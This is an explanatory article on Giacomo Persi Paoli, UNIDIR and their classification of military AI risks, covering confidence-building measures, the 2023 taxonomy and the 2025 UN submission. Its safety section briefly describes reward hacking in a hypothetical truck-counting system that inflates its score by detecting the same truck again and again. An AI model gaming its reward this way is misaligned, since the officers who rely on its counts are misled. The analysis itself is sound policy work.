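# Giacomo Persi Paoli and UNIDIR on classifying AI risks to international peace and security

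## Who Persi Paoli is and why UNIDIR classifies AI risks

Giacomo Persi Paoli is a specialist in arms control and new technology. He has led the Security and Technology Programme at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva since at least 2020. The programme studies how artificial intelligence (AI) and cyber operations affect peace between states. Since 2022 it has tried to give governments a shared risk taxonomy for military AI, a scheme that sorts the dangers into named categories. The aim is for states to agree first on what could go wrong, then look for practical steps that make an accidental war less likely.

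Persi Paoli served for 14 years as a warfare officer in the Italian Navy and then worked as associate director at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, according to UNIDIR's staff biography, *Giacomo Persi Paoli*. At RAND Europe he ran the work on defence science and technology and directed a centre for foresight studies. His present position is slightly unclear. UNIDIR called him head of the programme in *A new home for AI governance*, an interview of 17 June 2026, but by August a UNIDIR staff page listed his colleague Francesca Bosco as acting head.

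### What UNIDIR can and cannot do

A United Nations history dates UNIDIR's founding to 1980. The General Assembly made it autonomous in 1982 and, according to a 1984 United Nations document, decided that voluntary contributions from states and from public and private organisations would fund its work. UNIDIR does research, brings diplomats and experts together, and advises governments on request. It answers to a board of trustees and reports to the General Assembly every year. No government has to disclose a system, stop using one or sign anything because UNIDIR recommends it.

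UNIDIR can help states make their own arrangements work. UN members keep a directory of officials whom other governments can contact about cyber incidents. UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) describes how the institute helped run the first simulation exercise for that directory, with more than 130 contacts from about 80 states.

The same report lists revenue of $12.7 million for 2025, of which the UN's regular budget supplied about $786,000, mostly for the salaries of the director and one senior officer. The rest came largely from 44 donors, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Only 7 per cent of the donors' money came without conditions on its use. Microsoft gave $250,000, more than China, France, Russia or the United States gave individually.

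Microsoft has supported the Security and Technology Programme for some years. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020) listed the company as a funder of the programme, alongside Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland. They also argued that industry should have a larger place in arms control talks because most AI expertise is now in companies. That reason does not depend on who funded the programme, but readers of the recommendation should know that Microsoft was a funder.

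### Confidence-building measures

The practical steps UNIDIR has in mind are confidence-building measures (CBMs). A CBM is a step, usually voluntary, that makes states less likely to mistrust or misread one another, such as announcing a military exercise in advance or letting foreign officers watch it. Unlike arms control in the strict sense, in which states give up or limit weapons, a CBM often lets a state keep every weapon it has. This makes CBMs easier to accept but also limits what they can achieve.

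The modern practice grew out of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre tell the history in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Both superpowers accepted that war might come, but neither wanted to start one by accident or misunderstanding. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders.

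In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which is probably the clearest example of how a confidence-building measure (CBM) works. It regulated dangerous manoeuvres and the harassment of ships, so captains had agreed rules for judging a rival vessel that came close. It also gave the two navies a way to tell each other about submarines and fleet movements, and set up regular meetings where admirals could argue about incidents. It did not require either side to scrap any ships.

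European states took up the idea more widely. Ioana Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, traces the term to the Helsinki conference of 1975, where 35 states agreed to announce military activities, exchange information about them and allow observers. The Stockholm Document of 1986 added verification, and the Vienna Document of 1990 added measures such as evaluation visits and yearly exchanges of military data. The method then spread to fields where there is less to inspect. In 2013 a UN group of government experts recommended voluntary measures for outer space, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) agreed on sets of cybersecurity measures in 2013 and 2016.

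Confidence-building measures (CBMs) have a mixed record. India and China had CBMs for their disputed border, but these did not prevent the clashes of 2020. Horowitz and Scharre think the measures probably reduced the deaths, since both sides mostly kept to earlier agreements and avoided firearms. They also found that the great powers have few shared interests in cyberspace, which gives CBMs little basis there. Puscas adds that states can carry out a measure selectively, use it to deceive, or drop it when their domestic politics change.

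### AI in military decisions

In 2020 Persi Paoli and colleagues asked which arms control tools could work for AI. They focused on decision-support software, which sorts intelligence, flags possible targets or predicts what an opponent will do, and then gives the result to an officer. They left out weapons that choose their own targets because diplomats were already discussing those. Arms controllers had paid little attention to decision support, partly because a person still makes the decision. The researchers did not find this very reassuring, because if the software misreads a sensor, the officer decides on false information without knowing it. Armed forces also don't count such software as a weapon, so it can enter service without the testing and oversight that a weapon would get.

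They grouped seven concerns by whether the weakness lies in the technology, its users or its surroundings. On the technology, they pointed out that a category such as "hostile action" is imprecise. Observers may disagree about whether an action is hostile or helpful, and the software will favour one interpretation. It also learns from past data, which may be biased or may not fit a fast-changing conflict.

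Some users accept a system's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias, and others reject it merely because a machine produced it. The system's surroundings also pose risks, because an enemy will try to fool it. Researchers had already altered images so that a classifier mistook a plastic turtle for a rifle. Systems can also trigger one another, as trading algorithms did in the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when US shares lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes. These cases come from laboratories and stock markets, so they show that such failures are possible, but not how often to expect them in a military headquarters.

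AI failures can affect international security by causing escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Persi Paoli and colleagues argued that AI blurs the line arms control had drawn between safety, which concerned accidents, and stability, which concerned leaders who might choose to escalate. When officers hand part of their judgement to systems they do not fully understand, a conflict can intensify even though no leader intended it. On this view, a software fault is also a diplomatic problem, which is the main reason for a disarmament institute to study how machine learning fails.

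They did not expect states to negotiate a single treaty on military AI in the foreseeable future, and looked instead to existing law and voluntary steps. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare, and states could agree to review decision-support software in the same way. Governments could also publish their rules for such software, including how they test it and conduct the legal reviews.

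Confidence-building measures for military AI are hard to verify. The paper borrows from the OSCE a list of what makes such measures succeed, and one item is that others can verify them. But it also describes military AI as a "double black box", opaque software inside a secretive organisation. If a government publishes its testing procedure, a rival can see what the government has promised but has few ways to find out whether it keeps that promise.

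### Talk of an arms race

Persi Paoli and colleagues also objected to the phrase "AI arms race". They wrote that AI is an enabling technology, not a weapon in itself, and, more importantly, that the phrase encourages a "closed, opaque and competitive culture" in which armed forces rush unsafe systems into use to be first. They wanted discussion to focus on a more constructive aim, such as making the technology more reliable and easier to explain, which they thought would give both states and companies a reason to work on standards. A few like-minded states could voluntarily adopt such standards first, and others might follow.

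Horowitz and Scharre raised a similar worry five months later, but for different reasons. They called fears of an arms race overblown, because military spending on AI was then fairly modest and looked more like the routine adoption of computers. But they worried that each side might cut its testing short for fear that the other would deploy first. They cited as precedents poison gas in the First World War, which competition may have brought into use sooner, and commercial pressure in self-driving cars and aircraft autopilots.

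The two papers agree on the danger but disagree somewhat on its cause. Changing the language should help if talk of a race drives the haste, but it will not do much if the cause is fear of what a rival is building. In that case, states need information about each other's actual conduct. Neither paper tests its claim. Fear of a rival seems the stronger explanation because it has at least some historical parallels, and it leads more directly to CBMs.

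Horowitz and Scharre also proposed them because autonomous systems can cause problems even when they work as designed. Soldiers on a disputed border can understand an order to defend the territory without starting a war, but a machine follows its programming even when it no longer suits the situation. If the machine operates without a radio link, its commanders cannot call it back after a ceasefire. If it opens fire, the other side cannot easily tell whether anyone meant it to. Horowitz and Scharre admit that human troops cause some of the same problems. For example, the Battle of New Orleans was fought after the peace treaty was signed because the news travelled slowly. They expect autonomous systems to make such problems harder to manage.

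Among other measures, they suggest marking vehicles to show how autonomous they are, keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas, and holding talks between armed forces. They also propose an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. They offer these ideas for study and do not press for any one of them. One drawback they raise is that a country that holds back because it trusts a code of conduct will be exposed if its rival cheats.

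### The plan of 2022

Puscas, an AI researcher in Persi Paoli's programme, drew on both works in 2022 when she wrote the framing paper for a new UNIDIR project. She judged a blanket ban on AI "both unfeasible and unrealistic". She did not argue the point at length, but she listed military uses ranging from logistics to target identification, and it is hard to see how one ban could cover them all. Her judgement leaves open whether states could ban a particular kind of weapon.

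States had been discussing one kind of AI risk since 2013, in talks on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts specific arms. Puscas thought these talks could not deal with the full range of risks, whatever their outcome. The talks concentrate on the critical functions of weapons, which leaves out much of the software that armed forces use for planning, intelligence and supply. National policy did not fill the gap, because most states had no published AI strategy and few had one for defence.

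She planned for UNIDIR to map the risks first and then discuss measures with states, companies and researchers. She gave two reasons for this order. Specialists in cybersecurity, machine learning and human behaviour each study their own class of failure, so policymakers lack a view of how the failures connect. The consequences of a failure also vary a great deal with the setting, so a measure that suits one case may be useless in another. A planning error that sends equipment to the wrong unit need not raise tension between states, but a drone that strays over a border during a crisis might.

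Mapping the risks before discussing specific measures takes time. Horowitz and Scharre had already discussed such measures without a complete map, and Puscas herself allowed that states could begin with a limited agenda and add to it. She also noted that the CBMs for biological weapons and for outer space have treaties behind them, while military AI has none. This leaves states with fewer places to negotiate, however thoroughly the risks are mapped. The first phase led to the 2023 classification.

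### Who wrote what

Persi Paoli runs the programme, but he should not be credited with everything it publishes. UNIDIR's papers carry a notice that their views are the responsibility of the individual authors, and he did not write several of the central ones. Puscas is the sole author of the framing paper and thanks Persi Paoli for "substantive input and guidance". Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) refer to two other UNIDIR reports with a single named author, one by Sarah Grand-Clément on military AI beyond weapons and one by Yasmin Afina on regional consultations.

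Persi Paoli is the first author of two 2025 texts. He and Afina wrote *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) to advise governments that were preparing their views for the UN. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues also made their own submission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace*. UNIDIR then published that paper under the same title (2025), with the programme as author.

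| Year | Document | Authors | Persi Paoli's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | *Modernizing Arms Control* | Persi Paoli and colleagues (Vignard, Danks, Meyer) | First of four authors |
| 2022 | Framing paper on CBMs | Puscas | Input and guidance |
| 2023 | Classification of AI risks | Puscas | Advice |
| 2025 | Briefing note for states | Persi Paoli and Afina | First of two authors |
| 2025 | Submission to the UN | Persi Paoli and colleagues (Afina, Grand-Clément, Puscas, Mohan, Abowitz) | First of six authors |
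| 2025 | UNIDIR's edition of the submission | UNIDIR | Citation credits the programme |

Four dangers recur, unevenly, across the programme's work: technical failure, misuse, proliferation (the spread of weapons or of military AI to more actors), and escalation together with miscalculation. Persi Paoli and colleagues covered operators who use a system badly but excluded harmful use by criminals and other non-state actors. Proliferation has no separate heading in their three groups or in the framing paper, and first gets one in 2023.

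There is also no good evidence that Persi Paoli works from a fixed list of four risks. In the 2026 UNIDIR interview, he named proliferation and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out sequences of actions with little human direction, among the subjects for new research. Robin Geiss, the institute's director, made the remarks about escalation and miscalculation in that interview.

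## UNIDIR's 2023 classification of AI risks

On 12 October 2023 UNIDIR published Puscas's *AI and International Security*, the map of risks it had planned the year before. The paper divides the risks into two groups of three categories each. The technology group covers the ways AI systems fail, come under attack or mislead their users. The global-security group covers the ways AI could intensify a conflict, help weapons spread or lead states to misjudge one another.

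| Group | Category | Examples on Puscas's chart |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of the technology | Safety | Brittleness, specification problems |
| Risks of the technology | Cybersecurity | Attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability |
| Risks of the technology | Human–machine interaction | Automation bias, badly calibrated trust |
| Risks to global security | Miscalculation | Forecasting tools, language models in intelligence work |
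| Risks to global security | Escalation | Nuclear risks, disinformation |
| Risks to global security | Proliferation | Weapons of mass destruction, AI and autonomous weapons |

### Method and definition of risk

Puscas worked mainly from existing research and interviewed seven experts. They included Andrew Lohn and Helen Toner, who had written on how machine learning fails; Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; and Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist who studies escalation. The experts gave her judgements more than data. For instance, Hendrycks told her that 98 per cent of researchers were working on making AI more capable rather than safer, a figure best read as a rough impression.

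Puscas drew on a classification of security risks to commercial space missions to structure her own. Castanon Remy and Xu (2025), in *Towards a Systematic Taxonomy of Attacks against Space Infrastructures*, list its four categories as physical, digital, organisational and regulatory. None of the four is a heading in Puscas's scheme. She seems to have borrowed the general practice of sorting risks by type, source and effect.

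Puscas considered classifying the risks by the stages of choosing and attacking a target, or by separating AI that moves machines in the physical world from AI that handles information. RAND and two British institutes had already published their own schemes. She didn't claim that her classification was the only correct one, and admitted that the boundaries between categories are hard to draw for a technology with so many uses.

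Puscas defines risk in political terms, as the possibility that AI could make armed conflict more likely or otherwise damage international security. She names accidents and escalation, effects that states struggle to contain (such as the use of certain weapons), and rising tension between states. This definition suits a project on confidence-building measures, which exist to prevent such outcomes. Engineers usually define risk by combining the probability of an event with the harm it would do, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does in its guidance on AI. Puscas's definition leaves out probability, so it can list remote dangers alongside common ones.

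The scope had also widened since 2022, when Puscas planned in her framing paper to cover military uses of AI. The 2023 classification covered AI in international security generally, including civilian tools such as drug-discovery software. This probably helps explain why proliferation became a separate category.

### Risks of the technology

In this scheme, safety risks are risks of failure without an attacker. The simplest example is brittleness. Puscas describes an image-recognition system that has learned from thousands of pictures of ships but still misses a ship when the weather changes. Part of the danger is that the system may work very well within its limits, so commanders who see good scores from tests within those limits get no warning. In 2023, she noted that language models handled unfamiliar material better, but that their wider range created new safety problems and required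 more testing.

Specification problems arise because designers must turn an aim into something a machine can pursue. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the system receives a number after each action, such as +1 for a good one and −1 for a bad one, and learns to get the highest total. Sometimes it finds a way to raise the total without doing what the designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

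Puscas gives the hypothetical example of a target-recognition system that is rewarded for detecting military trucks in a given area. The system may learn to circle a small part of the area and detect the same truck repeatedly. This raises its score but makes the count worthless, and an officer who trusts the count could mistake one vehicle for a convoy. Puscas adapted the example from a well-known story about a cleaning robot that is rewarded for picking up dust, so it throws dust down to collect it again.

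Designers could repair the truck counter by rewarding only new trucks, but they would have to foresee the trick or notice it in training. Puscas says that developers catch many such failures, though it is not practical to assume they will catch them all. Reward hacking can occur in exactly the conditions designers planned for, so testing on more varied terrain wouldn't necessarily expose a bad reward. More varied testing would help with brittleness, where a system fails because conditions have changed.

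A system can also pick up a false association from its data. Puscas imagines an uncrewed ground vehicle that often encounters trees near warehouses and comes to treat the two as connected. People may not notice this until the vehicle reaches a place where the pattern doesn't hold.

Cybersecurity risks involve someone who wants the system to fail or to give up its secrets. Puscas sorts the attacks in the way computer security specialists usually do:

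- An attack on confidentiality extracts hidden information about a model or the data that trained it.
- An attack on integrity corrupts the system's data or inputs so that it gives wrong results.
- An attack on availability slows the system down or stops it.

Integrity had received the most attention from policymakers by 2023, partly because the demonstrations were striking. In one, researchers changed an image of a stop sign too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier read it as a yield sign. In another, digital patches hid military aircraft from software that searched aerial images. The researchers did not test printed patches on a real aircraft, so the result suggests a battlefield method but does not prove that it works.

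Attackers can compromise a weapon without reaching it directly. Developers often adapt models that large companies have trained, and if someone tampers with one of those models, every system built on it can inherit the fault. Drones that share code may also share a weakness, so an attacker who takes control of one could take control of the whole fleet. Puscas thought attackers had the advantage, because attacking a system generally takes less expertise than building it and because a defence against one attack often leaves the system open to others. She acknowledged that many attacks are laborious and that good defences make them harder.

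The third technology category concerns people. Operators need calibrated trust, which means trusting a system about as much as its abilities deserve. Automation bias can make them miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or follow its advice when the advice is wrong. A long run of good performance makes this worse, since people stop paying attention and lose practice. Puscas also cites Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's hypothesis that people who know almost nothing about AI tend to avoid it, while those who know a little tend to over-trust it. If they are right, a short introductory course could leave operators worse at judging the system.

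Her main case is the US Army's Patriot air defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18 in 2003, killing three people. The operators had ten seconds to overrule the computer, their displays were confusing, and they were poorly trained. They trusted the system, and later investigations did not find them negligent.

Puscas attributes the deaths to a mix of causes that did not include a failure of the system itself. But by her own evidence, the case also belongs under safety, because operational training had already revealed that the Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, and nobody corrected this or put it into the training protocols. The Patriot was an older kind of automated system that did not learn from data, so the case is good evidence about how operators behave but weaker evidence about modern AI. It does show that having a person in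 the loop is not enough if that person has ten seconds to decide and no good reason to doubt the screen.

### Risks to global security

Puscas uses "miscalculation" to mean decisions based on a misreading of an opponent or a military situation. AI can contribute to such decisions through its use in intelligence work. She cites an estimate that material from public sources makes up 80 to 90 per cent of intelligence activity in many countries. This is far more than analysts can read, so agencies have a strong reason to let software sort and summarise it. If the software misses a report or links two unrelated events, its summary can give a commander a false picture of the battlefield, which can lead to a decision to use force.

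Language models were the new element in 2023. That April, a technology company had demonstrated software that combined a chat interface with intelligence collection and suggestions for military action. Puscas objected that such models had no human sense of cause and effect and could produce useless or harmful analysis. This claim is one of the parts of the report most likely to become outdated as models improve. Lin-Greenberg asked whether a report for senior leaders should disclose that AI wrote it. The case for disclosure depends less on the models' limits, because readers need to know where an assessment came from even when the software is usually right.

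Forecasting tools present a similar problem with less material to check. Researchers in Munich trained a model on data about violence from more than 100 countries and used it to predict clashes in Burkina Faso in 2018. In July 2023 the US Army asked companies about a system that would predict enemy actions in real time. Puscas described the use of such tools as modest so far. A wrong forecast of an enemy attack is especially hard to catch, because the side that believes the forecast may strike first and never learn whether the attack was coming.

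Escalation can be deliberate, but the unintended forms matter more for this project. Puscas separates accidental escalation, which follows from a mistake or the wrong use of a weapon, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state deliberately does something it considers harmless but its rival sees as crossing a line. AI can contribute to both. A faulty system may fire at the wrong target, and even one that works properly may act as no experienced commander would, or so fast that people cannot stop the exchange in time.

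Puscas illustrates this with an air defence system at a military base. Its algorithm misclassifies an unusual glare on the horizon as incoming missiles, and the system, which has eight seconds to respond, launches interceptors. Another state detects the launch with its early-warning system, takes it for an attack and orders a counter-attack, although the first government has made no decision. In a more extreme version, an autonomous nuclear platform misclassifies a rocket test as an attack after someone has corrupted its data. This version looks remote, because Puscas expected nuclear states to be slow to adopt AI in command and control, given that the technology was too vulnerable and unpredictable.

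She thought AI more likely to appear in nuclear early warning, where it could speed up the analysis of sensor data but might also misclassify an ordinary movement as preparation for war. Governments do not publish how far they have gone, so outside assessments are limited. AI in conventional forces can also create nuclear danger, even when it works as intended. If faster sensors and more precise weapons threaten a state's nuclear arsenal, that state may fear losing its ability to retaliate and become more willing to use nuclear weapons early.

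Disinformation also falls under escalation. A convincing fake video during a crisis could increase fears of a surprise attack or put leaders under public pressure. It could also contaminate the public sources that intelligence agencies search, which could lead to escalation through miscalculation.

Proliferation covers both help with making weapons and the spread of AI itself. Puscas cites research from 2022 in which drug-discovery software designed new molecules, many of them toxic. AI might also open laboratory work to more people by reducing the practical knowledge it requires. How much this matters depends on how hard it is to turn a design into a usable weapon, and her two texts don't quite agree on that. In the full report, she describes the barriers to making the molecules as small. In the short version, *AI Risks Taxonomy*, she cautions that a result on a computer may not be easy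 to turn into a physical weapon. The cautious wording seems better founded, because the study she cites concerned design.

AI itself spreads easily because software is easy to copy and adapt. States and armed groups can add simple autonomy to cheap uncrewed vehicles, and AI could help less skilled attackers write malicious code. For more advanced systems, Puscas cites a catalogue of 24 loitering munitions, weapons that circle an area before striking, which showed that manufacturers were steadily adding autonomous functions. Proliferation leads to conflict between states less directly than the other categories of risk do. Puscas suggests that actors with little combat experience will field lethal systems under unclear rules, causing others to misjudge what they see. Proliferation also fits her definition of risk more simply, as an effect that states may be unable to contain.

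### The drone at the border

The report's surveillance drone scenario is the most useful for seeing how the categories connect. A state sends a drone to watch a highly contested border. Its developers have trained the navigation software on real footage and simulated flights, and the software supplements satellite navigation in case an enemy jams or fakes the signal. The landscape is cluttered with mountains, lakes and settlements. Near the border the vision system fails, and the drone flies into the neighbouring country's airspace at a time of high tension.

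Puscas classes this failure as brittleness. The neighbour sees only a military aircraft where it should not be. Its commanders may take the flight for a provocation or the start of an attack and open fire at once. A safety failure on one side of the border can therefore lead to a miscalculation on the other, and to escalation if the commanders fire.

If an attacker had instead corrupted sound software, the flight path could be the same, but the cause would fall under cybersecurity. The attacker might be a third party that wants the two states to fight. Puscas discusses this possibility in a separate scenario, where someone tampers with a combat drone's data so that it classifies civilian buses as military vehicles. The operators see a high confidence score and approve the strike. She warns that suspicion of outside sabotage can itself deepen mistrust and make the conflict harder to end.

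The drone might instead drift slowly enough for an operator to turn it back. In a case of automation bias, the operator does nothing because the map on the screen still shows the drone on the right side of the border and it has flown this route without trouble for months. The navigation error is still a safety problem, but it becomes an international incident because the operator trusts the display. If an armed group were flying the drone with software adapted from a commercial product, the case would also involve proliferation.

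These differences matter to the state that owns the drone, because the cause determines whether it would need wider testing for brittle navigation, better protection of its software against tampering, or new training and displays for its operators. The neighbour cannot tell the cause from the flight path and has perhaps a few minutes to decide how to respond. A quick, believable message that the flight was unintended would help it, and the same hotline could carry that message whatever the cause.

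The last steps of the scenario are less certain than the first. For *Wargame of Drones* (2020), Lin-Greenberg had groups of national security professionals respond to the shoot-down of a US military aircraft, telling some groups at random that it was a drone and others that it had a crew. The results supported his view that states show more restraint over drones. He explains in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that the side sending the drone has lost a machine and no people. This makes a spiral after the shoot-down less likely. The results are weaker evidence on whether the neighbour will fire in the first place, and it may even find it easier to shoot at a cheap target with nobody on board.

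### The case for two groups, and its cost

The drone scenario also shows why Puscas separated engineering faults from political effects and then linked them. An engineer may understand how changes in terrain can defeat a navigation system but not how the neighbour's air force will react, while the reverse may be true of a diplomat. A list of risks needs both kinds to show why a stray drone is dangerous and where to start repairing it. In a 2024 follow-up, Puscas used the two groups to pose separate questions for states, one set about measures for the technology and the other about measures for miscalculation, escalation and proliferation.

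Some governments were already describing similar risks. Puscas quotes papers from the 2023 talks on autonomous weapons in which the State of Palestine distinguished a weapon's safety from its security against outside interference. Russia listed non-state actors acquiring weapons, loss of control through technical failure or hacking, and wrong decisions by the system or its operator. These concerns fairly closely match proliferation and the three technology categories, even though the two delegations wanted different things from the talks. This is modest evidence that states could use her vocabulary without first agreeing on policy.

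A drawback of the classification is that its categories overlap. Puscas accepts that the risks are interrelated and that miscalculation can come before escalation. The overlap does little harm when tracing an incident, because several labels can apply to it, but it would cause trouble for anyone who wanted to count incidents or assign each risk to one government department. For example, one department could correctly record a stray drone as a software fault while another correctly recorded it as a border violation.

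The two groups do not quite form a chain from cause to effect. In the framing paper, Puscas asked why a system fails and then what the failure leads to, and treated dangers from working systems separately as "risk multipliers". The 2023 scheme's global-security group contains both the consequences of failure and the dangers from systems that work. A drug-discovery program that designs a toxic molecule on request has not malfunctioned, and neither has a precise conventional missile that frightens a nuclear-armed rival. Better testing would not remove either danger, and might increase it by making the tools more reliable.

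The evidence is also stronger for the technology group, for which Puscas cites laboratory results and the Patriot deaths. Her account of the global-security risks relies more on scenarios and reasoning from earlier weapons. In the conclusion, she acknowledges that some of the worst cases had not happened by 2023 and remained partly speculative, and she asks for caution about escalation and proliferation in particular.

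## Persi Paoli's 2025 account of the risks and the response of states

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to seek the views of governments, companies, researchers and others on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. Persi Paoli and five colleagues submitted a paper, which UNIDIR published in July 2025. They included most of the risks in Puscas's 2023 classification, but described the benefits of military AI first and arranged the risks to lead up to ten recommendations.

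### Three groups of challenges

The paper first defines "military", because armed forces do different work in different countries. Some police borders, fight organised crime or deliver medical supplies to rural areas, while others do little besides defence and combat. The paper proposes four groups of operations: armed conflict, other operations that require force, support for national security, and military assistance such as disaster relief. The groups overlap, since a counter-terrorism operation can legally become an armed conflict if the violence grows.

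They then sorted the problems into three groups. Technological challenges come from AI systems and their development, security challenges come from how the systems are used, and legal, policy and ethical challenges concern the rules and who is responsible.

| 2023 category | Place in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|
| Safety | Technological, split into data, opacity and testing |
| Cybersecurity | Technological |
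| Human–machine interaction | Technological, under "misuse or misunderstanding" |
| Miscalculation | Security, without a heading of its own |
| Escalation | Security, with disinformation now separate |
| Proliferation | Security, mainly AI reaching non-state actors; weapons of mass destruction have a short box elsewhere |
| None | Legal, policy and ethical challenges |
| None | Opportunities |

Bias in data is one of the additions. An intelligence system may treat anyone carrying a weapon as a threat, even where people customarily carry them. Software on a surveillance drone may take a civilian man for a combatant because its training data suggested that most combatants are men. These risks are inferred from failures in civilian AI, and the account includes no military cases.

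They also explain why military AI is hard to test. Brittleness matters more when allies share models and data, because one army may have tested a system in the desert and another may need it in snow. A system that keeps learning in service may no longer behave like the version that testers approved. They therefore want testing and legal review to continue for as long as a system is in use.

The paper uses the word "misuse" in two ways. In the technological group, it refers to operators misusing or misreading a system's output, deliberately or not, which includes trusting the system too much (automation bias) or too little. Hostile use by terrorists and other armed groups is classified under proliferation, in the security group. But the recommendations also include safeguards against "misuse" of dual-use technology, where the word seems to mean hostile use. The difference matters because better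 training for soldiers would reduce operators' mistakes but would not prevent a terrorist from using a commercial drone.

The legal, policy and ethical group includes the question of who is responsible when decision-support software misclassifies an object and soldiers then attack it unlawfully. States also disagree about whether existing law is enough. Some entries are gaps in governance, such as the lack of national strategies or of an intergovernmental process on military AI, and aren't risks to international security in Puscas's sense. Including them makes the classification less tidy but probably more useful to diplomats, who can fill these gaps themselves, unlike technical problems such as the difficulty of understanding neural networks.

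The opportunities range from predicting when equipment will need repair to advising whether a strike would cause excessive civilian harm. The account describes faster decisions as an advantage when discussing command, but as a cause of escalation when discussing security. It includes no method for weighing the two, so a government could accept the whole analysis and still buy a system that speeds up decisions.

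### The security risks

Escalation is the first of the security risks. In a "flash war", two opposing AI systems react to each other in microseconds, and the fighting intensifies before commanders can negotiate or stop it. Persi Paoli and his co-authors call this scenario "perverse yet plausible" and think agentic AI makes it more so. They give no real example, and the nearest precedent is still the 2010 stock-market crash that he and his colleagues cited in 2020.

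They also describe a slower version, in which decision-support software recommends a more aggressive action or an officer misunderstands its advice. This seems the more pressing danger, because it requires only one side to use a kind of software that armed forces already have, whereas a flash war requires both sides to have taken people out of the decision-making.

Persi Paoli's position on the arms race has shifted somewhat. In 2020 he and his colleagues objected to the phrase, but in 2025 he and his co-authors listed a race itself as a danger, because major powers are investing heavily and might field unproven systems or use battlefields as testing grounds. They also repeated the earlier warning that talk of a race encourages haste. Information about a rival's programme would reassure a government that wrongly thinks it is behind, but it could alarm a government that is in fact behind.

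Besides adapting commercial or open-source tools, armed groups could obtain military systems diverted to the illegal market. The authors expect diversion to increase as such systems become more common, so they call for strict procedures when armed forces retire them. Such procedures could keep an old drone from being sold out of a depot, but they would not affect a model that anyone can download. The authors are cautious about restricting open models because of concerns that limits could create inequities.

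The last security risk is disinformation. Fake videos or messages could confuse civilians or military units during a war, or interfere with peacekeeping. In 2023, Puscas had listed disinformation as a cause of escalation. The 2025 paper treats it separately, partly because it can destabilise a society from within.

### From risks to the ten steps

Seven of the ten steps are for national governments and their armed forces, two are for regional organisations, and only one is for the UN's member states acting together. According to the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), Persi Paoli said at a UN event in October 2025 that a report by the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain offered plenty of ways for states to reduce risks at home.

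The proposed step for the UN is a regular forum on military AI. States would begin with shared principles, perhaps borrowed from texts they have already agreed on, such as UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. They could later develop these into voluntary norms and still negotiate binding rules for particular uses. The summary that UNIDIR published in July includes voluntary norms, but the summary of its original submission does not list them among the UN proposals.

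The forum could also produce confidence-building measures (CBMs). The 2025 account suggests that states notify one another of certain exercises and deployments involving AI, and report accidents and near misses. In Puscas's scenario of the stray drone, advance notice of the flight might have made the neighbour less likely to take it for an attack. A report afterwards could have warned other states about the fault in the navigation software.

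Neither measure would help once a flash war had begun, because there would be no time to read a message. Two of the national steps come closer to helping. One includes a way for people to override a system in use, although this also takes time. The other, a national strategy that specifies in advance which uses of AI to avoid, is probably the better protection.

Other national steps match the risks more closely. Better data should reduce bias, and training should reduce automation bias. Controls over a system's whole life, including its retirement, are meant to address diversion. Military rules would make commanders responsible for AI systems as they are for human subordinates. None of the ten steps deals directly with disinformation.

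Incident reporting may be the hardest of these measures to carry out, since a government that reports a malfunction also tells its rivals about a weakness. The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. Its members are supposed to exchange information on their laboratories and research, but Puscas found in a 2024 report that they did so rarely and inconsistently. Some lacked trained staff, though unwillingness was the more persistent problem. Others sent wrong information by mistake, which can create suspicion even though the exchange is supposed to remove it.

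### What states would accept in 2024

UNIDIR had already asked diplomats to rate similar measures at a closed workshop in late May 2024. Delegates from all the UN's regional groups scored each measure on a list from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for expected impact. Puscas, who wrote the report with Persi Paoli's advice, does not say how many states took part. The table shows some of the average scores.

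| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice in testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Raise AI proliferation risks in other disarmament bodies | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Hold regular military talks on escalation scenarios | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Create a new international body for AI safety exchanges | 2.8 | 3.1 |
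| Set up a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates expected the most from an agreement on high-risk uses but found it less acceptable than several weaker measures. Puscas suggests this was because it implied a political commitment. National strategies were the most acceptable, perhaps because they require less of a government. Military talks scored well on both expectations and acceptability, and committed states only to dialogue. Because the number of participants is unknown, a difference of a tenth of a point means very little, but the gap between 3.7 and 2.5 is harder to dismiss.

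The workshop is the clearest documented case of states using the 2023 classification, which served as a basis for the discussion. It is weaker evidence that the classification helped them, because delegates scored measures rather than categories of risk, and UNIDIR had no comparison group working without the classification. One view at the workshop was that states should be open about how they see the risks, so that the definition of risk "is the same for everyone". This is close to Puscas's reason for mapping the risks first. There was also a complaint that talk of risks can obscure the benefits of AI.

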